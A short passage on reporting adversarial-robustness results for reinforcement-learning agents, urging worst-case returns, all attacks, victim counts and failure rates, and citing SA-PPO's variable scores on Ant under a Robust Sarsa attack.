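The report should give the lowest average return with its uncertainty, the attack that caused it, and the results of all the other attacks. It should also include the unattacked return, the number of attackers trained, their training curves and the number of separately trained victims. Sun and colleagues trained 21 victims for each robust method on the robots and reported the one with middling robustness, which is fairer than reporting the best but doesn't show how bad the worst was.

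A mean return can also hide complete failures. SA-PPO's mean score of 3,412 on Ant under the Robust Sarsa attack had a standard deviation of 1,755, so some episodes scored far below the mean. For a robot that could injure someone, the share of episodes that end in a dangerous failure matters more than the mean return.
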